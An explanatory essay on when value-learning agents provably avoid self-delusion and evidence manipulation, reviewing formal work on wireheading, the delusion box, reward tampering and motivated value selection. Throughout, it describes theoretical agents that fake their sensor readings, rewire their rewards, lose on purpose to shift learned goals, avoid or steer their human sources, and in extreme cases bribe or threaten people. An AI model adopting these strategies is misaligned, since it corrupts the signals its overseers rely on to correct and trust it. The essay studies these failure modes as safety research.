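# Self-Delusion and Evidence Manipulation in Value-Learning Agents: When They Are Provably Avoided

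## Background: agents that must learn what to want

Value learning is an approach to designing artificial agents in which the agent does not initially know what it should want and has to infer it from evidence, such as rewards, answers to its questions or human behaviour. The agent tries to infer a utility function, a rule that assigns to every state of the world a number for how good that state is. The approach appeals to designers because many goals are hard to write down. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of making humans happy.

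The agent acts while it learns, and its actions can change the evidence it learns from. It may alter its own input so that what it observes no longer reflects the world (self-delusion). It may also act so that the evidence points to a goal that is easier to satisfy, either by corrupting a sensor or by choosing whom or what to ask (evidence manipulation). The older word "wireheading" covers any gain in reward or apparent utility that comes from subverting the signal instead of improving the world. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. The paper classes wireheading as a kind of reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking exploits a measure that works as designed but captures the goal badly, whereas a wireheading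 agent interferes with the measurement.

Several authors have proved that, under stated conditions, a value learner has no incentive to delude itself or manipulate its evidence. Their proofs use the same few terms.

### Histories, environments and beliefs

In each turn, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, which in many models includes a numerical reward. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) fix the number of turns in advance, so a history is complete after the last turn. Even with only two possible actions and two possible observations, the number of possible histories grows from four after one turn to more than a million after ten.

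An agent's policy gives the probability of each next action for every history. An environment gives the probability of each next observation for every history and action. Together, they determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. Before it has seen anything it assigns each candidate environment μ a probability, the prior. After a history h it revises that number by Bayes' rule and obtains the posterior:

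P(μ | h) = P(h | μ) P(μ) / P(h)

The term P(h | μ) takes the agent's actions as fixed and measures only how well μ predicted the observations. The agent therefore learns about the world from what it observes after acting, not from its choice of action.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. All the agents below choose the action with the highest expected value, but they differ in what they count as value.

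### Three designs

Everitt and Hutter compare the designs in a one-shot setting. The agent takes one action a, the world ends up in a state s, and the agent observes a reward r. The agent assigns probability B(s | a) to reaching s after taking a, and probability B(r | s) to observing r in s.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises observed reward:

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

The formula contains only observed reward, which may differ from inner reward, the true utility of the state before any distortion of the signal. Suppose a chess program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program will try to win, but Everitt and Hutter point out that a sufficiently capable one will modify its sensors so that they always report 1. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal version in which the optimal policy rewires whenever it can if rewiring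 yields more than every genuine reward. AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, is the best-known theoretical model of a general agent, and it also maximises observed reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe that AIXI natively represents only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and they extend it to more general utility functions.

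A utility agent maximises a given function u of the state:

V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) u(s)

The agent no longer uses a reward signal. If the utility function u assigns 1 to winning positions on the board, a false sensor reading gains the agent nothing, because it leaves the board unchanged. However, the designer must now write u, and u has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world. In a neural network, that representation may be opaque to the people who built it.

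The value learner is an attempt to get the benefits of both. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that assigns each of them a probability in the light of the interaction history. If g is the history so far, the value of the next action a is

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | g, a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

where h runs over the complete histories that could follow. (Dewey's utility functions score whole histories and not single states.) The factor P(h | g, a) is the agent's forecast of how things will go, its own later choices included. The inner sum scores each possible future by every utility function in the pool, weighted by the probability that function would have once that future had come about. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* stresses the same feature of the rule: the agent judges a future by the distribution over utility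 functions that would hold in it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a household robot assigns probability 0.6 to its owner wanting tea and 0.4 to coffee. Serving the right drink has value 1, and serving the wrong one has value 0. When asked, an owner who wants tea always says "tea", but an owner who wants coffee also says "tea" three times in eight, out of politeness. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is tea, with expected value 0.6. If it asks, it hears "tea" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75, and its probability that the owner wants tea rises to 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. It hears "coffee" with probability 0.25 and is then certain that the owner wants coffee. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85, so the robot asks because the answer helps it serve the drink its owner wants.

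But the probability P(u | h) depends on h, and the agent's actions make up half of h and influence the other half. So an action can raise V(a) in two ways, which the formula does not distinguish. It can make the world better according to the likely utility functions, or it can lead to a history after which the rule gives more probability to a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

The formula also does not require the rule P(u | h) to come from sound inference. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a post that defines reward learning as any mapping from complete histories to probabilities over reward functions, notes that only some such mappings have a matching prior. In a related criticism, Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that Dewey's formulation fails to distinguish between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart by observation.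 In his own version, the probability that a utility function is correct depends on the world and not on the history. Everitt and Hutter ask whether each design is easy to control and whether it avoids wireheading, and for value learning they answer "depends" to both questions, because both outcomes depend mostly on the rule.

### Why a Bayesian cannot plan to be persuaded

There is one kind of rule for which the worry seems to vanish. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave a name to an elementary fact of probability: the average of the posterior, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each piece of evidence is, equals the prior. For a hypothesis H and evidence E that may or may not turn up, the derivation takes one line:

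P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

The robot's beliefs satisfy this condition. Its probability for tea will be 0.8 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, so the expected value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6, which is its current value. A likely rise of 0.2 balances a less likely fall of 0.6. Individual answers still change the robot's beliefs substantially, which is how it learns. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in a fridge should not change my belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk should.

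Armstrong connects this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds roughly that an agent who knows what its future probabilities will be should already have them. He extends the idea to values with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability that any given utility function is correct.

An honest Bayesian is an agent that updates with the same probabilities it forecasts with, and takes its own actions into account in both. Such an agent cannot make a plan that it expects, on average, to shift its belief. It may ask at breakfast or at midnight, ask twice, or ask a neighbour. Each plan gives a different spread of posteriors, but the average is always the prior, 0.6. A more informative question widens the spread without changing the average, and this wider spread is why asking is worth more than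 not asking.

This average is calculated from the agent's own beliefs, so someone with different beliefs can expect a different result. Suppose a neighbour is 90% sure that the owner wants tea. She puts the probability that the robot will hear "tea" at 0.9375, so she expects its probability for tea to rise from 0.6 to 0.75, towards her own. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, proves a general result of this kind. Under certain ordering conditions, a Bayesian expects a more informative experiment to bring another Bayesian's average estimate closer to her own prior average. On average, the evidence also moves the robot towards the truth. If the owner wants tea, the robot's expected posterior for tea is 0.8, and if the owner wants coffee, it is 0.3. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a symmetrical example in which the prior is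 0.50 and the expected posterior is 0.60 if the hypothesis is true and 0.40 if it is false. None of this helps an agent steer itself, since it does not know which case it is in.

So an agent can gain from self-persuasion only if some assumption fails. One possibility is that the agent forecasts with one set of probabilities and updates with another. Suppose the robot can play a recording of its owner saying "coffee", and its rule for revising P(u | h) uses only the word, not its source. The robot correctly forecasts that it will hear "coffee" and that its rule will then make it certain the owner wants coffee. By Dewey's formula, playing the recording and serving coffee is worth 1, compared with 0.85 for asking. But by the robot's current probabilities, the same plan gives the owner the right drink only 40% of the time. An agent that updated by Bayes' rule would recognize that the recording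 says "coffee" whatever the owner wants, so it would keep its probability of tea at 0.6 and see no reason to play the recording.

The other possibility is that the agent's plan can change whether the proposition is true. Yudkowsky's statement concerns a *fixed* proposition, one whose truth the plan does not alter. An agent that can make a proposition true can rationally plan to end up believing it.

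### An envelope the agent can write itself

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that will be written in a certain envelope an hour from now. The agent can write in the envelope itself. If the goal its designers had in mind would earn it 1, and a goal of its own devising would earn it 10, it does best to write its own. It then correctly believes that the envelope will hold the easy goal, because it put the goal there, so it makes no mistake in probability and deceives nobody about what the envelope contains.

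Change the instruction to the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour *ago* and the problem goes away, provided that the agent really follows the instruction. The contents are now a fact about the past. The agent can find them out or fail to, but a forged note tells it nothing about the original. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a similar case, which a contributor to the forum LessWrong recounts: somebody seals a description of a set of values in an envelope and then builds an agent whose final goal is to realise whatever the description contains. (Armstrong and colleagues also have a counterfactual wording, about what the envelope would have held had nobody switched the agent on.)

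To call the agent with the hour-old envelope safe is to make three claims that need separate support: that it has no incentive to manipulate evidence, that it never does, and that it learns the truth.

An agent has no incentive to manipulate evidence when no manipulative action has a higher expected value than the best action that leaves the evidence alone. Most of the proofs establish this. The two actions can still tie, in which case the agent may take either.

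Everitt and Hutter are careful about claiming that their agent never manipulates its signal, since this is a claim about behaviour. The agent might still corrupt the signal by accident, or someone else might corrupt it. They think accidents are unlikely because self-delusion normally takes deliberate effort, but they assume this rather than derive it. A trained agent may also behave differently from an optimal one. In the experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents wireheaded a reward signal even though solving the task was the optimal policy in every setting checked.

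An agent with no incentive to manipulate evidence may still fail to learn the truth. A robot that ignores every answer and keeps its probability for tea at 0.6 forever conserves expected evidence perfectly and has no reason to tamper with anything, but it learns nothing. An attentive robot also learns nothing about which drink its owner wants if the owner always says "tea" regardless. Nobody has manipulated the evidence, but it carries no information about the drink. Everitt and Hutter therefore argue separately that their agent learns. The agent has no incentive to delude itself, and they assume that delusion happens only by deliberate choice. The observed reward therefore equals the inner reward, so applying Bayes' rule to the observed reward works as well as applying it to the inner reward.

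## Self-delusion: the delusion box and utility defined on states

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) introduce the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and ask which kinds of agent would use it. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation, and the box, which turns it into the observation the agent receives. The box applies a function d from observations to observations, and the agent writes the program that computes d. Each action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged.

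The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot respond to the delusion. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that its exploration has made P(DB), the probability it assigns to the environment containing a delusion box, high enough for each argument.

### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau's agents all maximise expected future utility, where utility is a function of the history of actions and observations. They differ in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to near and distant steps.

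The reward-seeking agent takes its utility from the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to report 1 at every step. Using the box is therefore worth at least P(DB) per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P(DB) r̄ + 1 − P(DB), where r̄ is the average reward from honest work. (This bound generously grants the agent full reward in every world that has no box.) The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

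P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that gets 0.5 per step without the delusion box switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that gets 0.9 does not switch until it is 91% sure. Getting more without the box delays the switch, but only getting exactly 1 per step rules it out.

The goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when its observations pass a given test, and every step of delay halves the value. Suppose honest success takes 10 steps, but a sequence of only 3 observations would pass the test. Faking the sequence is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻³ and honest work at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. This argument works only if faking is faster than honest success. If the honest route is already the shortest sequence that passes, the threshold is 1 and the box offers no advantage.

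The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so the agent makes about log₂(1/p) mistakes before it settles on a true hypothesis with prior probability p. Suppose worlds with a delusion box have a total prior of 1/16. After about four mistakes, the agent is convinced that it lives in one of them. Its particular world might have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and learning to predict that world would take about a hundred mistakes. Long before then, the agent can stop making mistakes by programming the box to print a predictable sequence.

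The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function −P(h), where P(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with the history h, and it counts this utility only at a single step a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent gains utility by ruling out environments, so it looks for observations it did not expect. If it fills its observations with the output of its own program, it learns nothing about the inner environment and cannot bring P(h) below the total prior of the environments with a box. Unaltered observations can push P(h) further down, towards the prior of the true environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the box.

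Of the three agents that use the delusion box, only the reward-seeker can delude itself and still see the world accurately. It overwrites only the reward, whereas the other two must overwrite what they see. This difference matters when the agent's code is at risk. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite that code. In a special case, a reward-seeker can either keep its code or become a simpleton that sets the box to output 0 forever. An intact agent always sets the reward to 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code has survived. The optimal reward-seeker therefore acts like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It needs accurate information about threats, and it still has that information. A blinded prediction-seeker faces a dilemma, because it would make prediction errors if it watched for danger.

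### How far these arguments go

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also says that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. But he notes that they work for any prior over histories, so the conclusions do not depend on the peculiarities of AIXI.

The argument about the knowledge-seeker is the least complete of the four. It concerns an agent that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau only say that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The argument also does not rule out occasional use of the box.

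Even if the argument is sound, it covers few cases. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), says the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. Randomness is a problem because P(h) can be low for two reasons. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that the probability such an agent gives to an observation combines its uncertainty about which environment it is in with the noise inside each environment. A fair coin stays unpredictable however well the agent understands it. The utility function −P(h) therefore rewards learning in deterministic environments, but in noisy ones it can reward watching coin tosses, and a box that could toss coins could supply as many as the agent wanted.

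The closely related entropy-seeking agent has the same weakness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both describe it as distracted by noise in stochastic environments. They contrast it with an information-seeking agent, which maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment is the true one.

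A more basic limitation is that very few people want an agent whose only purpose is to find things out. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function and its way of weighting time are both very specialised, whereas designers need a remedy that works for agents with many different goals. In his book, he adds that knowledge-seekers are susceptible to what he calls unintended instrumental actions, which are harmful steps that an agent takes because they serve its utility function.

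### Hibbard's answer: utility computed on a model

Hibbard's proposal starts from introspection. While writing, he cannot see his dogs, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and he assumes they are resting because he cannot hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of the world, not from current observations. He has a reason to avoid delusions, because they would damage the model he relies on to look after the dogs.

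The formal version has two steps. The agent first infers a model from its history, choosing the program q that maximises P(h | q) P(q). Such a program has internal states that the agent may never observe. The agent then computes utility from those states, weighted by their probability given the history:

u(h) = Σₛ P(s | h, q) u(h, s)

where s runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The observations still matter, but only as evidence about s.

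In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's present value. Normally it can see the variable, but it can also throw a switch that replaces what it sees with a value of its own choice. If it keeps watching the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The agent therefore leaves the switch off, because with the switch on it could only guess and would average 0.5.

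If we define the same utility function on the observation instead of the variable, the agent can throw the switch, set each observation to match its previous action and score 1 every time. The world, the switch and the agent's knowledge are the same in both versions, which differ only in what the utility function is defined on.

In the other example, the agent must match a hidden variable, which it has to infer from two variables it can observe. The variables follow a regular cycle, but on each step there is a 1% chance that one of them departs from it. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the correct model will not falsify its observations. If it did, it would miss the random departures, and its estimate of the hidden variable would grow steadily worse. He thinks such agents generally avoid self-delusion for this reason, because to score well they need sharp probabilities for the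 states they care about, which requires them to keep observing the environment.

Hibbard notes that this reason does not hold in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Continued observation then has no extra value, so the agent neither gains nor loses by deluding itself. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion, and the arguments he is answering have much the same limitation. His answer does not contradict them, since Ring and Orseau's agents compute utility from observations alone. Hibbard's agent also uses its actions, which is how it learns that throwing the switch cuts off its view.

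Hibbard proves that the agent will not rewrite its utility function into one that makes the box attractive, provided that the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate, the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates every possible rewrite with its current utility function, and by that standard no replacement can do better than keeping the current function and choosing well at each later step. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives a human equivalent. Hibbard avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his family, which he values now.

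### Why the delusion drops out

Everitt and Hutter replace the examples with a theorem, but in a simpler setting where the agent acts only once. They divide each state s into an inner state, here written x, and a delusion d. For the chess program, x includes the board position and d is the condition of the sensor. The delusion now acts only on rewards, so the observed reward is d applied to the inner reward.

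A utility function is inner-state-based if it gives the same value to u(x, d) whatever d is. One can then simply write u(x). Everitt and Hutter's Theorem 22 states that an agent with such a function has the value function

V(a) = Σₓ B(x | a) u(x)

The proof takes a line or two. By definition, V(a) adds up B(x, d | a) u(x, d) over all combinations of x and d. Since u does not depend on d, the terms that share an inner state can be grouped:

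V(a) = Σₓ [B(x, d₁ | a) + B(x, d₂ | a) + …] u(x)

The bracket is the total probability of reaching x across all delusions, which is B(x | a), so the delusion no longer appears in the formula.

Suppose the chess program wins 60% of its games when it plays to win, with utility 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It can also resign, and it can make its sensor always read 1.

| Action | Expected observed reward | Expected utility of the board |
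|---|---|---|
| Play, sensor intact | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Play, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Resign, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward fixes the sensor and does not mind whether it plays. An agent that maximises the utility of the board plays. It is indifferent about the sensor, however, since the first two actions tie at 0.2. The theorem removes the incentive to delude oneself but supplies no incentive against it. Hibbard's examples supply one by giving the agent later decisions for which it needs its senses. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his model-based functions differ in spirit from theirs. They reply that a similar argument against wireheading seems to apply to both.)

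The theorem needs utility to depend on the *inner* state, and a function of the full state is not enough. Everitt and Hutter show this with a utility function that simply equals the observed reward:

u(x, d) = d(u′(x))

where u′ is the function that generates the inner reward. This is a perfectly legitimate function of the state, because the state includes the sensor. But its value for the three chess actions is the middle column of the table, so the agent fixes its sensor just as a reward-seeker would. The proof breaks down at the grouping step, since terms with the same x and different d now have different utilities. Moving from rewards to states therefore achieves nothing by itself. The designer must also keep the sensor out of the utility function.

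A designer may achieve this only approximately. Everitt and Hutter call a utility function ε-approximately inner-state-based if no delusion changes the utility of any inner state by more than ε. Their Theorem 25 shows that V(a) is then within ε of the value it would have if every state kept its inner part but had no delusion. The proof replaces each utility with its undeluded value, which changes it by at most ε. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the average also changes by at most ε.

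So an agent will never give up more than ε of genuine value, compared with the best honest action, to delude itself. With ε = 0.01, the chess program will not resign, because that would give up 1.2. But it was previously indifferent to tampering with its sensor while it plays, and it may now have an incentive to do so, worth up to 0.01. Whether that incentive is harmless depends on how much is at stake in the agent's other choices.

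Everitt and Hutter suggest a family of functions that might keep ε small. Each function takes the state as a long string of bits, scores every short window of the string with the same rule, and adds up the scores. If the sensor occupies 5 bits out of 10,000 and each window covers 10, only 14 windows touch the sensor. With scores between 0 and 1, tampering can change a total in the thousands by at most 14. This could still outweigh a real improvement that affects only a dozen windows. The construction also assumes that the string is laid out roughly like the world and that people care about all parts of the world about equally. Everitt and Hutter leave the plausibility of these assumptions to further research.

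### Tampering that always pays

Reward tampering is an agent's interference with the process that produces its reward. The delusion box is one way of doing this, and the rewiring in Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is another. Nayebi uses a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model in which the agent cannot see the state directly and acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. The model discounts rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each time step. Nayebi adds an action, REWIRE, that replaces all rewards from then on with a constant c, which he assumes is more than twice the largest genuine reward.

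In the proof, rewiring yields c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ), while an honest plan yields at most M / (1 − γ), where M is the largest genuine reward. With M = 1, c = 2.5 and γ = 0.9, rewiring yields 25 and an honest plan at most 10. Neither formula depends on the agent's belief, so the agent rewires regardless of which state it thinks it is in. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker needed to be fairly sure that its box existed, but here the agent knows what the action does. Nayebi notes that the same comparison works in environments where rewards depend on the whole history.

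The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about c, which is stronger than tampering requires. Showing that the agent prefers to tamper takes only c > M. The factor of two is for another part of the proposition, about luring the agent into catastrophic states. Ring and Orseau use a still weaker assumption, since their box gives no more than the maximum legitimate reward and they need only that the average reward without the box is lower. The proof also counts c from the step on which the agent tampers. If the new rewards began one step later, an agent with a small enough γ could do better by not tampering.

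The proposition applies to agents that maximise whatever reward stream they receive, not to an agent that keeps scoring states by the original reward function after the stream has changed. One could add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has rewired, and define utility as c when the flag is on and as the genuine reward when it is off. Utility would then be a function of the state, but the agent would still rewire, for the same reason as in Everitt and Hutter's example.

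### Somebody has to write the function

The designer still has to write the utility function, and Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the environment is fully known, as in chess, the designer can program both the model and the utility function in advance. If nothing is known about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world is only partly known, so the designer has to write a description in advance and hope it matches something in the model the agent eventually learns.

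Hibbard's own example shows how matching a description to the learned model can fail. The utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the model contains exactly one such variable. The description would match nothing if there were none and would be ambiguous if there were two. For a more realistic goal, such as keeping a certain John Smith healthy, the agent must recognise both John Smith and health. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, but he assumes that the matching algorithms exist and does not develop them.

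The agent's model must also be accurate. In his 2013 note, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Theorem 22 does not rule out such mistakes. It uses the agent's own probabilities B(x | a), whether or not they are accurate, so even an agent with a badly mistaken model has no incentive to delude itself.

Even with an accurate model and a reliable way of matching descriptions to it, the designer would still have to know what to describe. A win at chess is easy to describe, but Hibbard argues in his book that no set of rules is adequate for human values and that machines should learn them statistically from people. The agent would then be uncertain about its own utility function and would depend on evidence that it can influence.

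## Evidence manipulation: when the goal itself is being learned

A designer who cannot write down the right utility function can give the agent a pool of candidates and let it use rewards to learn which one is correct. Everitt and Hutter call this value reinforcement learning. They prove that without a further constraint, the agent values its actions just as a reward maximiser does, and so has the same incentive to tamper with its sensor, even though the candidate utility functions depend on the state of the world.

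### How the value learner turns back into a reward maximiser

The setting is the same one-shot model as before, in which a single action a leads to a state s. If u* is the true utility function and d is the sensor's delusion, the agent observes

r = d(u*(s))

Its beliefs B(s | a) and B(r | s) take the condition of the sensor into account.

A second distribution, C, covers utility functions. It starts from a prior C(u) and sets C(r | s, u) to 1 if u(s) = r and to 0 otherwise. After observing r in s, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

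C(u | s, r) = C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

The denominator is the total prior probability of the functions that assign r to s. This rule would be correct if r were the inner reward, but the agent never sees the inner reward, so Everitt and Hutter substitute the observed one. C therefore treats every reward as if it had come through an intact sensor.

The value of an action is then

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) B(r | s) Σᵤ C(u | s, r) u(s)

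As in Dewey's formula, the agent scores each outcome using the probabilities it will assign to the utility functions after seeing the evidence. The unconstrained value learner takes the action with the highest V(a).

Lemma 27 states that this V(a) equals the expected observed reward. The proof looks only at the innermost sum. Once the agent has observed r in s, every function with u(s) ≠ r has probability 0. The remaining functions all assign r to s, and their probabilities add up to 1, so their weighted average is r:

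Σᵤ C(u | s, r) u(s) = r

Substituting this into the formula gives V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) B(r | s) r, which is the reinforcement-learning agent's value function.

This result does not depend on the prior over utility functions. It would hold however carefully a designer chose the pool of functions, even if every function in it depended only on the inner state. Theorem 22 protects an agent with a single fixed utility function because tampering cannot change the score of any inner state, but here tampering can change which function assigns the score.

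The proof needs at least one function in the pool to assign the observed reward r to s. Otherwise, C(r | s) is 0 and the posterior from Bayes' rule is undefined.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess program that can reach two inner states, a neutral one and one in which it has lost. It can also set its sensor freely. The pool contains two utility functions, which both assign 0 to the neutral state. For a loss, u₁ gives −1 and u₂ gives 1. The true function is u₁, and the program's prior is C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

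Suppose the program loses with its sensor fixed at 1. It observes 1 in the losing state, which u₁ says is impossible, so

C(u₂ | loss, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The program now assigns probability 1 to u₂, the goal of losing. Under u₂ the loss is worth 1, so the whole plan has value 1. The table compares this plan with the honest alternatives. Its last column scores each outcome using the prior instead of the posterior.

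| Action | Observed reward | Probability of u₂ afterwards | V(a) | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor intact | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (probability 1/3) | 0 or 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1/3 |

An ordinary reward maximiser would do equally well by fixing the sensor at 1 and staying in the neutral state. The value learner gains nothing from that, because neither of its functions assigns 1 to the neutral state. The lemma does not apply in this case, and Everitt and Hutter set the value to 0. The value learner can benefit from a false reward only in a state to which some function in its pool assigns that reward, and here the only such state is defeat. So in this example the value learner has a reason to lose that the reward maximiser lacks.

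The program also expects its probability for u₂ to rise from 1/3 to 1, which no consistent Bayesian can expect. After losing, it will observe 1 from the broken sensor with certainty under B, but with probability only 1/3 under C. The program forecasts with B and updates with C, much like the robot that plays itself a recording of its owner saying "coffee".

An agent can also learn its goal from evidence other than reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a person's utility function from the person's actions, and in one version of apprenticeship learning it asks the person what to do. Everitt and Hutter fit both into their model by letting r stand for the person's action or advice and C(r | s, u) for the probability that someone with utility function u would give it. Lemma 27 does not carry over directly, because an action is not a number and so cannot equal the value of a utility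 function. But the agent can still gain by falsifying what it sees or hears if the false evidence favours a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### Cake or death

An agent can also manipulate evidence without tampering with its sensors. Armstrong calls it "motivated value selection" when an agent's current values influence which values it goes on to learn. He thinks the problem is hard to avoid, because an agent with no values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. An agent that can predict people's answers can choose its questions to get answers that suit its current values. It might ask particular people, wait until they are tired, use leading questions, or pick simple examples that it will later generalise in the direction it prefers. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

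His worked example borrows its choice from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that the correct utility function counts cakes and that it counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is right, at no cost, and it will fully accept the answer. If e is the evidence so far and w is a complete possible world, the agent should choose the action a that maximises

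Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σᵤ P(u | w) u(w)

where P(u | w) is the probability that u is correct in world w. If the agent asks, it expects to hear "cake" or "death" with equal probability. It will then bake one cake, worth 1, or cause three deaths, worth 3, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it asks.

Suppose the agent can predict that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay at 50–50 until it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1, because it leads to one cake, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore doesn't ask and causes three deaths, a tactic Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then sacrifice up to 1.5 to hear an answer it could already predict.

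The forum post *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* lets the agent choose whom to ask. A hundred people called Happy Harry all answer "Cake!", and one Gory Gertrude answers "Death!". With Armstrong's original numbers, asking a Harry is worth 1 and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent seeks out Gertrude. It does this even if nobody lies and every sensor works perfectly.

### Conservation of expected ethics

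In each of these cases, the agent can foresee which way its values will move, but it has not yet moved them. Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics rules this out, because no action a may change the expected probability of any utility function u:

E[P(u | a)] = P(u)

Asking the programmer satisfies the condition when the agent doesn't know what the answer will be. The probability for cake is then equally likely to go to 1 or 0, so the average stays at 0.5. If the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake", the average is 1 and asking violates the condition.

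An agent that obeyed the principle would adopt an answer as soon as it could foresee it. The post *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* explains that once such an agent knows a human would say "cake", it knows it should value cake and doesn't need to ask. Asking and not asking are then both worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Armstrong shows that the principle is still too weak when a statement combines facts and values. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy one. It will find out before it acts, so it expects to make three of whichever is easy, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. If the agent hears this, it will make one of the hard option, worth 1, so it prefers not to hear it. If the source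 were instead going to say that the moral option is the easy one, hearing it would be worth 3, and the agent would strongly prefer to listen.

Yet the expected probability for cake is 0.5 whether the agent listens or not. If cake is easy, listening lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0, and if cake is hard, listening raises it from 0.5 to 1. The two shifts cancel out in the average. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact h:

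E[P(u | h, a)] = P(u | h)

In this version, the agent already believes that if death is easy, death is wrong. It expects to make the hard option whether or not it listens to the source, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

According to Armstrong, an agent that uses his value formula and satisfies the stronger condition seems to be immune to motivated value selection. It still looks for information about values when this will improve its decisions, but it doesn't want the information for its own sake. If it couldn't affect the world, it would be indifferent to any change in its values. Armstrong doesn't construct such an agent, and he suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful unless one restricts the range of h. He then describes a different kind of agent that is indifferent to having its values changed.

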